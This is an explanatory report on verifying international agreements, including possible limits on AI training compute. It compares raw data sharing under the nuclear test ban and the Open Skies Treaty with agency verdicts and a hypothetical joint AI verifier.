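# Sharing raw monitoring data for independent national analysis as a way to verify agreements, including agreements on AI

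## Who holds the data and who reaches the verdict

Verification is how one party to an international agreement finds out whether another is keeping its promises. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The monitored state is the state whose territory, facility or computers the others check. A verifying state is one that wants evidence that the monitored state complies. In most arms agreements, each party has both roles.

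Treaties differ in who holds the monitoring data and who decides what it means. The nuclear test ban and the Open Skies Treaty, which covers observation flights over members' territory, give member states the sensor records themselves and let each government draw its own conclusions. Under international nuclear safeguards, an agency gathers the records, keeps most of them confidential and reports what it found. A newer option for agreements on artificial intelligence is the joint AI verifier, a single AI system that the parties would operate together. It would analyze the monitoring data and issue a verdict that they had agreed beforehand to accept. When does sharing the data with rival states work better than having an agency or a joint AI system judge it for them?

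### From the sensor to the verdict

Picture a data centre full of AI chips, in a state that has promised not to train models above a certain size. The agreement puts a power meter on the chips. (Nobody has signed such an agreement, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that engineers could add to existing hardware.) Between that meter and a finding that the state has kept or broken its word lie five steps:

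1. Capture. The meter records how much electricity the chips draw, moment by moment.
2. Authentication. The verifying state satisfies itself that the record came from that meter and that nobody altered it on the way. Seals on the casing and digital signatures on the data do most of this work.
3. Distribution. The record goes to whoever the agreement entitles to see it, which could be one inspectorate, every member state or only a computer inside the building.
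4. Analysis. Someone works out from the readings what the chips were probably doing.
5. Verdict. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether that counts as a breach.

Capturing, authenticating and distributing the data are mostly matters of engineering and access. Analysis requires technical judgement, while the verdict also requires political judgement. An analyst can be nearly certain that a facility ran a forbidden computation, and her government can still decide to keep quiet because an accusation would harm it more than the breach did. How states respond to a verdict, such as by imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty, is a separate decision.

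The meter's uninterpreted readings are raw monitoring data. A data product is something an analyst or program makes from raw data. In the test-ban system, the raw data include recordings of ground motion, and one product is a list of seismic events with their estimated times and places. In the data centre, the product everyone would want is an estimate of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

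Such a product can hide a great deal of judgement. Suppose a facility has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and runs them for 90 days. Their theoretical maximum is about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. No facility reaches its maximum, and some of the chips may have been answering users' questions instead of training a model. An analyst who thinks training used 40 per cent of the maximum gets 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while one who thinks it used 12 per cent gets 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the agreement sets its ceiling at 10<sup>25</sup>, the first analyst finds that training used about three times the limit and the second finds no violation, though both worked from the same untampered records. The meter cannot settle the disagreement because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, devices of this kind cannot show what computation the chips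 are performing.

A government that receives only the finished estimate has to take the 40 per cent assumption on trust. With the raw data, it can at least test that assumption against the readings and substitute its own. This is the basic case for sharing raw data, and it is strong wherever the monitored state can accept the risks of sharing them.

A hash commitment can help when some records are too sensitive to hand over. The monitored state runs the record, such as a log of a training run, through a standard function that produces a short fingerprint, and gives the verifying state only the fingerprint, which does not reveal the log. If the log must be disclosed later, the verifying state computes the fingerprint again, and even a one-character change would produce a different result. The commitment therefore fixes the record's contents on the day it is made, even if the record is disclosed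 much later or never. It does not show whether the log was true when written, so it cannot replace a trustworthy sensor.

### Where the judgement can sit

An international body can hold the data. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, its staff draw conclusions from what they find, and its Board of Governors decides whether a state has failed to comply. The Board is not a fully detached judge, because its governors represent 35 member states and vote on the decision. But they vote on a report, and the member states do not each receive the inspectors' measurements to analyze themselves.

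The test ban leaves the judgement with each state. Its International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna collects, processes and distributes the monitoring data, and a national data centre (NDC) in each participating state receives the data and advises its government on them. The IDC also does a good deal of analysis, including the event lists, but it does not declare that an event was a nuclear explosion, because the treaty reserves that conclusion for the member states. States can therefore share much of the analysis and still reach their own verdicts.

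No joint AI verifier exists, but one could work as follows. Two rival governments agree on a model and the exact software around it, after each has inspected both for hidden flaws, and install them in a building they guard together. The system analyses logs from both countries' training facilities, reports one of three results (within the limit, over it, or unable to tell), and then deletes the logs. A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes parts that might be used to build this arrangement, though it does not propose the arrangement itself. One is a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure jointly. Another is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run code both have reviewed on inputs each keeps private, so that each learns only the result. The brief adds that this confidentiality is probably not secure against every attack a state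 could mount, which is a serious reservation for an agreement between major powers.

Sharing raw data requires the monitored state to let its rivals keep the records, and the rivals to employ people who can interpret them. With a common judge, states can disclose much less and need much less expertise, but they have to trust the judge, above all when they lose. Sharing data on a nuclear test reveals little extra, since the shock wave from a large explosion crosses borders whether or not anyone consents. Inside an AI data centre, the records may be the thing most worth stealing. Even the number and location of the computers could reveal strategically sensitive information, a problem that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief calls the "transparency-security tradeoff".

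### Why the question arises for AI

No treaty limits the training of AI models. Proposals for one tend to start from computing power because chips are physical objects that take up space, draw power and can be counted, whereas many properties of an advanced model are hard for even its own developers to verify, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. The chips also come from very few places. According to the brief, a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. However, a developer can rent machines in another jurisdiction, and experts disagree widely about how feasible it is to build verification into the hardware itself. Their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

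The two states whose agreement would matter most, the United States and China, have been talking on and off since 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis, describes a first intergovernmental meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima later that year that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue, although at first only China announced it.

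The US-China AI dialogue first met in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's account, which places the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts, which match closely. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. (The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Neither passage mentions monitoring, data or limits on training.

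Progress since then has been modest. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained publicly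 how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement resembles the start of an arms-control commitment, but it is still a promise without any of the five steps described above.

The dialogue's second round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which named He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, as Bessent's counterpart in the September round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, still treated what developers must do before releasing a system as a question for the two governments to take up next.

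Few observers expect a treaty soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society expects a looser set of measures to emerge over a year or two, with technical exchanges between expert bodies and narrow confidence-building steps on risks both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

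According to the same analysis, the people in both capitals who know how to test advanced models are not the people with authority. The main American repository of testing expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is not a regulator and works with AI companies by voluntary arrangement. China has no evaluator of advanced models with clear authority. Each government therefore has trouble getting from technical analysis to an official verdict at home, even before it considers a rival's data.

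Little of this data is collected domestically either. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao said that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but that current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory while it develops a model. In the United States, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed giving evaluators such a place, but regulation does not require it. An international system could in principle install its own sensors, as the test ban's system did, but it would be starting almost from nothing.

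The incident channel, the one mechanism the two governments have agreed to create, raises a small version of this problem. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chan gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the system came from the other country, that country's government would want to convince its rival that nobody had ordered the attack. It could send only its conclusion that the attack was an accident, which the rival would believe only as far as it trusted the sender. Or it could send the system's logs and let the rival's own specialists judge, but this would show them how an advanced AI system works and where its safeguards failed.

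Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA also interviewed, thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks whether the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) similarly wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the matters for the November round included which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. The September texts commit the two governments to a channel but do not specify what information it would carry.

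## How the nuclear test ban shares its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Its negotiators specified what information states would share, down to the list of sensors and the order in which results go out. The treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring system runs every day. A preparatory commission in Vienna operates the system and already uses the name of the organisation it will become if the treaty takes effect, the CTBTO.

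Suppose a state secretly explodes a small nuclear device in a tunnel at noon. What does a government on another continent learn, and when?

### From the tunnel to Vienna

The explosion sends waves through the rock, and the fastest reach the far side of the planet in about twenty minutes. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations to record such waves. Fifty primary stations stream their recordings continuously to the IDC in Vienna, while 120 auxiliary stations send segments of their recordings when the IDC requests them. Another 11 stations detect sound travelling through the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air that are too low in frequency for people to hear.

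The remaining 80 stations monitor the air for radionuclides, the radioactive atoms that a nuclear explosion produces. All of them collect airborne particles. Under the treaty's plan, half would also measure noble gases such as xenon, which can seep out of a tunnel that traps everything else.

Identifying a nuclear test takes more than one type of sensor. Seismic and acoustic recordings can show where an event happened and whether it might be man-made, but they cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, a description of the centre's work. Detecting radionuclides can prove that an explosion was nuclear but does not show where it happened, so analysts have to use weather data to trace the air back to where it might have come from.

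CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. The stations send their recordings to Vienna over satellite, cellular and internet links, with digital signatures to expose tampering. The same network carries raw data and finished products to the member states. All this traffic averaged 36 gigabytes a day in 2025, which would fit on a memory stick, so sending all the data to every member state is fairly easy, at least technically.

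### What the centre makes of the recordings

A seismic recording is mostly background noise. The first program in the chain compares the signal's strength over the last few moments with its average over a longer period. When the ratio crosses a threshold, the program registers a detection and measures the signal's arrival time, direction and strength. Most detections are false, as many as 90 per cent according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013). In the week of data used to test the paper's software, the IDC's analysts had identified 832 events from roughly 120,000 detections.

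The hard step is working out which detections at different stations came from the same event. The IDC does this automatically several times as more data arrive, and then its analysts review the results.

| Data product | When states receive it | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 | 1 hour after the event | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations, automatic processing |
| Standard Event List 2 | 4 hours | Adds infrasound and auxiliary seismic stations |
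| Standard Event List 3 | 6 hours | Adds data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Within 2 days | Analysts' corrections to the automatic results |
| Automatic Radionuclide Report | At least 2 days after the material reaches a station | Automatic processing of the sample's radiation |
| Reviewed Radionuclide Report | About 3 days after collection of the sample | Experts' review of the same measurements |

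The government on the other continent could therefore see a first estimate of the tunnel explosion's time and place at one o'clock. The IDC also uses that first list to choose which auxiliary stations to ask for more data. The third list is out by six in the evening. Analysts then correct arrival times, add detections that the software missed, separate events that it combined and delete the ones that never happened. The wind can take days or weeks to carry radioactive evidence to a station.

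An event enters the Reviewed Event Bulletin only if it meets certain rules, the most important being that at least three primary stations detected it. Analysts save the events that fall short in a longer list, the Late Event Bulletin. A very small test might be on that list or on no list. The three-station rule reasonably limits the workload, but it reflects a judgement about which events deserve attention, and a state that receives the raw data can judge differently. Its analysts could start from two faint detections and look for a third at seismic stations outside the treaty's network.

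After review, the IDC screens events by applying standard criteria and setting aside those that look like natural phenomena or non-nuclear human activity. One criterion is depth, because nobody can place a bomb 300 kilometres underground. The IDC also publishes a number showing how well each event meets the criteria. According to Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, the criteria aim for high confidence that no nuclear explosion gets screened out, so many harmless events remain on the list. Remaining on the list is therefore weak evidence of a test, since it means only that the IDC could not confidently attribute the event to another cause.

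### The judgement left to each state

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* sets the rules for this data sharing. Paragraph 18 of Part I requires the IDC to supply its products to all member states free of charge. These products must be "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements remain the responsibility of the states. Paragraph 20 gives states "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the monitoring data, raw or processed.

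In the tunnel case, the IDC could report the location and depth of an event whose features do not match an earthquake's. Days later, it could report xenon at a station downwind and provide a map of where the air might have come from, but it would not announce that the state had tested a nuclear weapon.

That step is left to each government and its NDC, which is often an existing earthquake institute or radiation agency. According to Coxhead and Jepsen, an NDC may only read the IDC's bulletins, re-examine events that worry its government, or process all the raw data with a system comparable to the IDC's. It can also add its own evidence, since the treaty allows states to use national technical means such as satellites. Two governments with the same treaty data may therefore base their judgments on different evidence.

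Coxhead and Jepsen stress that the treaty leaves both the technical and the political judgement to states, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear safeguards give the technical part to an international secretariat. They see the test ban's arrangement as both a problem and an opportunity, because states have to build up national centres and get them to cooperate, but can decide how to do it.

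Only states have open access to the data. Authorised users reach it through secure government accounts, and researchers need a contract. At the end of 2025, 28 such contracts covered 60 users in 13 countries, according to the CTBTO. Tsunami warning centres also receive data under separate agreements. These civil uses help governments justify the expense of a system built mainly to detect nuclear explosions, which almost never happen.

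### How negotiators divided the work

*A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) traces the CTBT back to 1954, when India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed an end to nuclear testing. This was long before anyone had a good way to verify a ban. Plans from the late 1950s would have put control posts on the territory of the nuclear powers, but the talks stalled partly over who would staff the posts and how many inspections each side would accept. The talks produced a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which are the hardest to tell from natural events.

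Seismologists then spent two decades on a less intrusive approach. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva created a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group kept working even in years when nobody was negotiating a comprehensive ban. It planned the exchange to supply data for governments' own assessments, so they could cooperate on the engineering without first agreeing on who would judge compliance.

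Three large trials followed. In the first, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged measurements that their own analysts had read off the recordings, such as the arrival times of waves. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged large numbers of recordings. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington all processed these, so nobody had to rely on the sender's analysts to read them correctly. The third trial, which began in 1995, used a single centre near Washington, which received data continuously from primary stations and on request from auxiliary ones. The treaty's system closely follows that design.

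When negotiations on the treaty text began in 1994, delegations still had to decide how much the single centre should do. The main argument for a strong centre was equality between states. A state without seismologists gains little from raw recordings, and unless the centre helps it identify suspicious events, it will end up relying on a large power's opinion. An offender might also find it harder to dismiss a finding from an international body than an accusation from a rival.

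Those who preferred a weaker central body could answer that identifying an explosion as nuclear amounts to accusing a state, and that a secretariat answerable to all member states would come under pressure to reach a particular conclusion. States with extensive intelligence also had reason to make the judgement themselves, because they might hold evidence they would never show an international staff and would not want a public finding made without that evidence to contradict them.

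Both concerns shaped the 1996 text. The IDC screens events but does not identify them. Any state can ask it for a detailed expert study of an event, free of charge. As a compromise, paragraph 21 of the protocol lets a state write its own screening criteria and have the IDC apply them routinely. The output counts as that state's product, even though the IDC's computers in Vienna made it. A small country can therefore decide for itself which events are suspicious without owning the computers needed to screen them, and the IDC does not have to endorse the result.

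The compromise works better for screening than for the last step. Someone in the small country still has to choose the criteria and understand the output. If the country has no experts, no service from Vienna can give it an independent opinion.

### NET-VISA, the program that proposes events

Analysts start from a list of events that a program builds from the raw data. For most of the IDC's history, this program has been Global Association, which groups detections using hand-tuned rules. Arora and colleagues found that the IDC's automatic system missed nearly a third of the seismic events in the size range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. They designed NET-VISA to replace the part of the system that groups detections into events.

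NET-VISA works in the opposite direction. It searches for the set of events that would best explain everything the stations detected, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first factor on the right, the prior, describes the usual pattern of seismic events. On average, 4.6 occur each hour, large ones are much rarer than small ones, and most happen where earthquakes have happened before. The second factor describes how each station performs. The model has learned from past data how likely the station is to detect a wave from an event of a given size, depth and distance, how large the errors in its measured arrival times and directions tend to be, and how often it mistakes noise for a signal.

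The model includes the probability that a station detects an event, so a missing detection also counts as evidence. If a nearby station should have clearly detected an event of the proposed size but recorded nothing, the proposed event becomes less probable. Older methods generally ignored missing detections.

No computer can try every possible combination of events, so the program improves its answer step by step:

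1. It treats each detection as the first wave from a shallow event and works backwards to a rough place and time.
2. It attaches other detections that fit the proposed event.
3. It tries 100 random changes to the event's position, depth, time and size, and keeps the best version.
4. It deletes any event that explains the detections less well than noise does.

The program repeats the second and third steps many times. Each remaining event has a score that compares how probable the data are if the event happened with how probable they are if it did not.

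The prior on location deserves suspicion in a system meant to catch secret tests, because a cautious violator might well choose a place without earthquakes. Arora and colleagues gave 99.9 per cent of the weight to the historical pattern and spread the other 0.1 per cent evenly over the globe. An event far from any recorded earthquake therefore starts with about a thousandth of the probability it would have if all places were equally likely. This is a penalty of 6.9 on the natural-logarithm scale the developers use to report scores.

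The penalty is trivial for a well-recorded explosion such as North Korea's 2013 test, which scored 821.5 in a later check. But one faint event in the 2013 paper, which the program built from detections at three stations, scored only 16.0. A 6.9-point penalty would remove over two-fifths of that score, and a small clandestine test could be just as faint. The even spread keeps the program from ruling out any location, but the program still favors some locations over others.

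In published tests, NET-VISA missed far fewer events than the old software, though the size of the gain varied. In the developers' test on one week of data, the old software found 69.7 per cent of the events in the analysts' Late Event Bulletin. NET-VISA found 88.5 per cent without reporting more false events, which cut missed events by about 60 per cent. The IDC then ran both programs side by side for three months in 2012, using different matching rules and the stricter Reviewed Event Bulletin. Of 7,898 events, the old software matched 5,921 and NET-VISA matched 6,814, so missed events fell by 45 per cent, from 1,977 to 1,084.

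The second figure better indicates what an operator would gain, because the IDC ran the test itself, in near real time and over a much longer period. Even in that test, about half of NET-VISA's 13,575 proposed events had no match in the bulletin. Some were probably real events too small to qualify, but with so many unmatched, the IDC still needs analysts.

The analysts also miss events. Arora and colleagues compared one week's results for the continental United States with a national earthquake catalogue that draws on many more stations. Of 132 catalogued events, the IDC's analysts had found 4, while NET-VISA found 19 from the treaty stations' data. Most of the events were very small, but the shared data contained real events that neither the old software nor the analysts had found, which is a good practical reason to let others analyse the data.

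The IDC has introduced NET-VISA gradually. Since 2018 its analysts have reviewed the old software's list of events first, then any additional candidate events from NET-VISA. In 2025 Working Group B, through which member states oversee the verification system, agreed to make NET-VISA's list the analysts' starting point after its experts reviewed six presentations on the plan. The CTBTO report for that year records the approval but does not describe the change as complete.

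NET-VISA used to update many of its parameters every week from the previous 60 days of analysts' results, and some experts worried that one bad update could disrupt operations. The approved version, described in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025), learns from roughly five to ten years of data and then keeps the same parameters for a year or more. Fixed parameters should also make it easier for an outsider to reproduce a result, since everyone can run the same model.

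States have several ways to check NET-VISA. Its list of events will go to authorised users alongside the reviewed bulletin, so a national data centre (NDC) can see what the analysts deleted or added. An NDC can also run the program, because the International Data Centre (IDC) includes it in NDC-in-a-Box, a free software package for national centres. According to *NDC-in-a-Box (NIAB) results of work in Australian NDC* (2025), the package is partly meant to let these centres reproduce the IDC's event catalogue independently. Australia's centre also runs NET-VISA on recordings from its own national network and other stations outside the treaty system.

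The rest of the IDC's software is harder to inspect. *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data processing systems*, by Arnal, Zachar and colleagues, describes code that has become brittle and expensive to maintain over more than 20 years. The IDC is replacing it with open-source software that records how each result was produced and matches what national centres use. Development is due to continue until 2028.

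Running the same program in Vienna and in Canberra is a good way to find a corrupted file or a wrong setting, but it is unlikely to reveal a flaw in the model, because both copies would share that flaw. To find such a flaw, a national centre needs the raw recordings and a different method, or at least a different prior.

### A working system without a treaty in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated. By September 2025 it had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025), but some of the 44 had still not ratified it. Aust and colleagues counted nine such states in 2008, including the United States and China. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the number back to nine.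 Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea, have not signed the treaty either.

Data sharing has carried on regardless, because access depends on signing the treaty, not ratifying it. The United States and China receive everything that ratifying states do, and they also contribute. In 2025 the Vienna organisation certified a new infrasound station in China and held a training programme in Dubna for operators of Russian stations. Member states have put about $3.1 billion into the organisation, around 80 per cent of it for verification, according to figures CTBTO (2025) published for a conference on bringing the treaty into force.

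The legal basis for the stations is patchy. Of the 89 states that host monitoring facilities, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement with the organisation, and 42 of these are in force. The others rely on less formal cooperation, which has mostly held so far. But a host that stopped sending data would break fewer commitments than it would if the treaty were in force.

States cannot request on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. After that, a state that suspects a test will be able to request one, which will need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council. A team of up to 40 people could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days, looking for cracked ground, listening for aftershocks and drilling for radioactive samples. All states would receive the team's report, and the Council would consider whether any state had broken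 the treaty.

Under the treaty, the shared data are thus meant to be the first stage of an investigation that also involves a collective body, the Council, and physical evidence. At present the Council does not exist and the investigation stops at the first stage. If no gas escapes from the tunnel in the example, governments will have a well-located event that looks like an explosion but no proof that it was nuclear. They can ask the suspected state for an explanation or take the matter to the UN Security Council, but they have no right under the treaty to inspect the site.

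## Open Skies images and missile telemetry

A seismometer can detect an explosion on another continent, but an aircraft has to fly over what it photographs. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, states therefore let their rivals' aircraft into their airspace. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service summary, President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused because it considered them espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The treaty was signed in 1992 and took effect in 2002, and its members had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019.

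### From the flight plan to the second copy

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) requires each state to accept a yearly quota of flights and allows it to make no more than that number itself. The United States had to accept 42, Russia and Belarus together 42, Germany 12, and Portugal 2. No state may use more than half of another's quota, so a large rival cannot take all the flights.

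Until 2021, Germany could photograph a tank depot in Russia under the Open Skies Treaty. It had to give Russia and the other members at least 72 hours' notice. When the aircraft landed, Russian inspectors checked that covers still blocked the sensors. Crews could open these covers only from outside, so nobody could take pictures on the way in. Germany then submitted its route, and the flight could start 24 hours later. Russia could propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but the changes could not put any part of the country out of view. Russian monitors flew on the aircraft, with one at each sensor control station, and nobody could transmit data from the air. Russia could also insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the Germans inspected the sensors and sent their own people along.

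After the flight, both sides watched the film go into sealed containers. The state that developed it had to let officials from the other state watch every step. If there was one original film, Germany kept it and Russia received a copy made directly from it. If duplicate cameras had produced two originals, the state that had not supplied the aircraft chose which one to keep. Whoever prepared the cameras could not know which film the other side would choose, so they had little to gain from tampering with one of them.

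The observing state also has to send every member a report of the flight within seven days of leaving, and any member can then ask for copies of the images. The copies cost very little, according to *Cooperative transparency* by Spitzer (2019), a physicist who attended the treaty's technical talks as an observer. So a state with no aircraft can study its neighbour's bases using the same images as the other members.

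Open Skies has no counterpart to the test ban's IDC, so nobody produces a common list of what the images show. All members sit on the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which discusses complaints about compliance and decides by consensus.

### Why everyone agreed to a weaker camera

The treaty permits four kinds of sensor and limits how much detail each may record, measured by how close together two objects on the ground can be and still appear separate.

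| Sensor | Finest detail allowed | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Still and video cameras | 30 cm | Type of land vehicle, aircraft or ship; layout of bases and missile sites |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Which vehicles and factories are warm, and so probably in use, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 m | Presence of large structures and ships, even through cloud |

The limits on image resolution are meant to let analysts identify major weapons reliably without studying them in detail, according to *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004). At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can count the tanks in a depot but, as Spitzer notes, cannot make out a tank's antenna. This works because the details the host wants to keep secret are much finer than those other states need to see. A limited sensor would be far less useful if the host wanted to hide the number of tanks.

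The host also knows in advance the most detail that any image can show, whoever flies the aircraft. It receives a copy of the images, so it knows exactly what the observer has. Because the sensors must be commercially available to all members, no state has to reveal a secret camera or worry that a rival has brought one.

Members enforce the limit mainly through the aircraft's height. For a digital camera, the width of ground that one pixel covers is:

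height × pixel width ÷ focal length of the lens

Germany's new aircraft has cameras with pixels 4.6 micrometres wide and lenses of up to 90 millimetres. With the longest lens, one pixel covers 30 centimetres from about 5,870 metres, which Spitzer gives as the height of the aircraft's high-altitude flights. At half that height, one pixel would cover 15 centimetres. Certification must therefore establish the lowest height at which an aircraft may use each camera, and the monitors on board check that the crew stays above it.

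Every member may take part in this certification. For digital cameras, the state that owns the aircraft first conducts long test flights, then gives the other members full documentation of the sensors and software. After a demonstration and a meeting to settle open questions, the members confirm the permitted heights at a final event. The process is slow. Germany received its aircraft in June 2019 and hoped to certify it in autumn 2020, but it was still not ready at the end of 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

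Images from trial flights before 2002 showed observers Russian military equipment that had been moved east of the Urals, where inspectors under a separate treaty on conventional forces could not go. One flight could cover 30 to 50 military sites. Germany paid about €50,000 to rent Sweden's aircraft for a flight, less than the same number of high-resolution satellite images would have cost.

But the host had at least a day to move equipment indoors or cover it, and low cloud could spoil a flight. Pictures could therefore provide good evidence that a site had at least 40 tanks, but only weak evidence that it had none.

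Commercial satellites later caught up in detail, with the best improving from a resolution of about 60 centimetres in 2004 to the treaty's 30 centimetres by 2019. But satellite companies could not match the authenticity of Open Skies images. A company collects and processes its images alone, using methods it doesn't disclose, whereas two rival governments oversaw every step of producing an Open Skies image, so neither could easily claim later that the other had faked it.

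### The quarrel over digital cameras

The treaty's negotiators had assumed black-and-white film. The Commission could approve new technology without sending the treaty back to parliaments, and work on digital cameras began in 2006. Russia was the first to present one for certification, in 2013. The United States took eight months to sign the certificate because some of its agencies suspected the camera could gather more than film. Washington eventually accepted the argument that an image with 30-centimetre resolution shows the same level of detail on either medium.

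That was true of the finest visible detail, but the agencies' concern was reasonable. The Russian camera also recorded colour, and computers can search and compare digital files much more easily than film. An observer could therefore learn more about matters unrelated to the treaty, even under the same resolution limit. But every member could obtain the same files, so Russia gained no exclusive advantage.

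Digital recording also required new safeguards against cheating. After a flight, specialists from both sides convert the camera's files into images in an agreed format, copy them, check the copies, and then erase the original files and confirm the erasure. The two states therefore keep a lightly processed version of the raw data, which they produced together using software that every member can examine. This is a reasonable compromise because nobody has interpreted the images yet, and neither side leaves with more information from the flight than the other.

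The disagreement resumed in September 2018, when every state present except the United States signed the certificate for a new Russian aircraft. The United States signed 15 days later. The Congressional Research Service says the American refusal delayed that year's flights, while Spitzer says a dispute between Georgia and Russia had stopped all of them. Spitzer's explanation fits better, since a two-week delay in September cannot explain a full year without flights.

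### Restrictions and withdrawals

The most damaging disputes were about where aircraft could fly. From 2010 Russia refused flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia, and it applied the same rule to South Ossetia. The treaty bars flights that close to a border with a non-member. Russia recognises the two regions as independent states, while the other members consider them part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing Russian flights over its territory. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it invited other members to fly there, but they did not, because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian.

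Also in 2014, Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said that one flight of that length could photograph up to 98 per cent of the region. Spitzer thinks complete coverage would require an altitude of 10 kilometres and almost no cloud, conditions that are rare, but that a single flight in good weather could capture most known military sites. The United States called the limit a violation and in 2017 restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in response. Each side also closed some airfields to the other.

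The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and left on 22 November, as Janes reported. Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing to allow flights over American bases on their territory and to give the United States no data from flights over Russia. On 22 December it gave them until 1 January to answer. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but were willing to keep discussing the matter in the Commission. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin, and Russia's withdrawal took effect that December.

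The United States and Russia, the two largest members, left more because of politics than because of data sharing. None of the disputes that Spitzer describes involved a forged image or a refusal to hand over a copy, and the joint procedures kept working through the war in eastern Ukraine. But the Russian ultimatum also exposed a weakness in the data rules. The treaty restricts the images to its members and its own purposes, but seals and signatures can't stop a member from passing on its copy. That mattered little while the United States was a member and could request copies itself. After it left, Russia feared that Washington would still get images of Russian territory from its allies while American territory was closed to Russian flights. Washington would probably have learned little from the images that it didn't already know from its satellites, so the loss of reciprocity may have mattered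 more than any particular secret.

The treaty is still in force, and flights continue. OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members, including Ukraine and Belarus, and describes monthly meetings. In 2026 Bosnia's defence ministry announced a German-led flight over the country for May (Avaz, *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*, 2026) and a Romanian-led one for September (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH u okviru „Otvorenog neba“*, 2026). These flights keep crews trained and procedures in use, but they provide little evidence about sharing between adversaries, because almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over one another.

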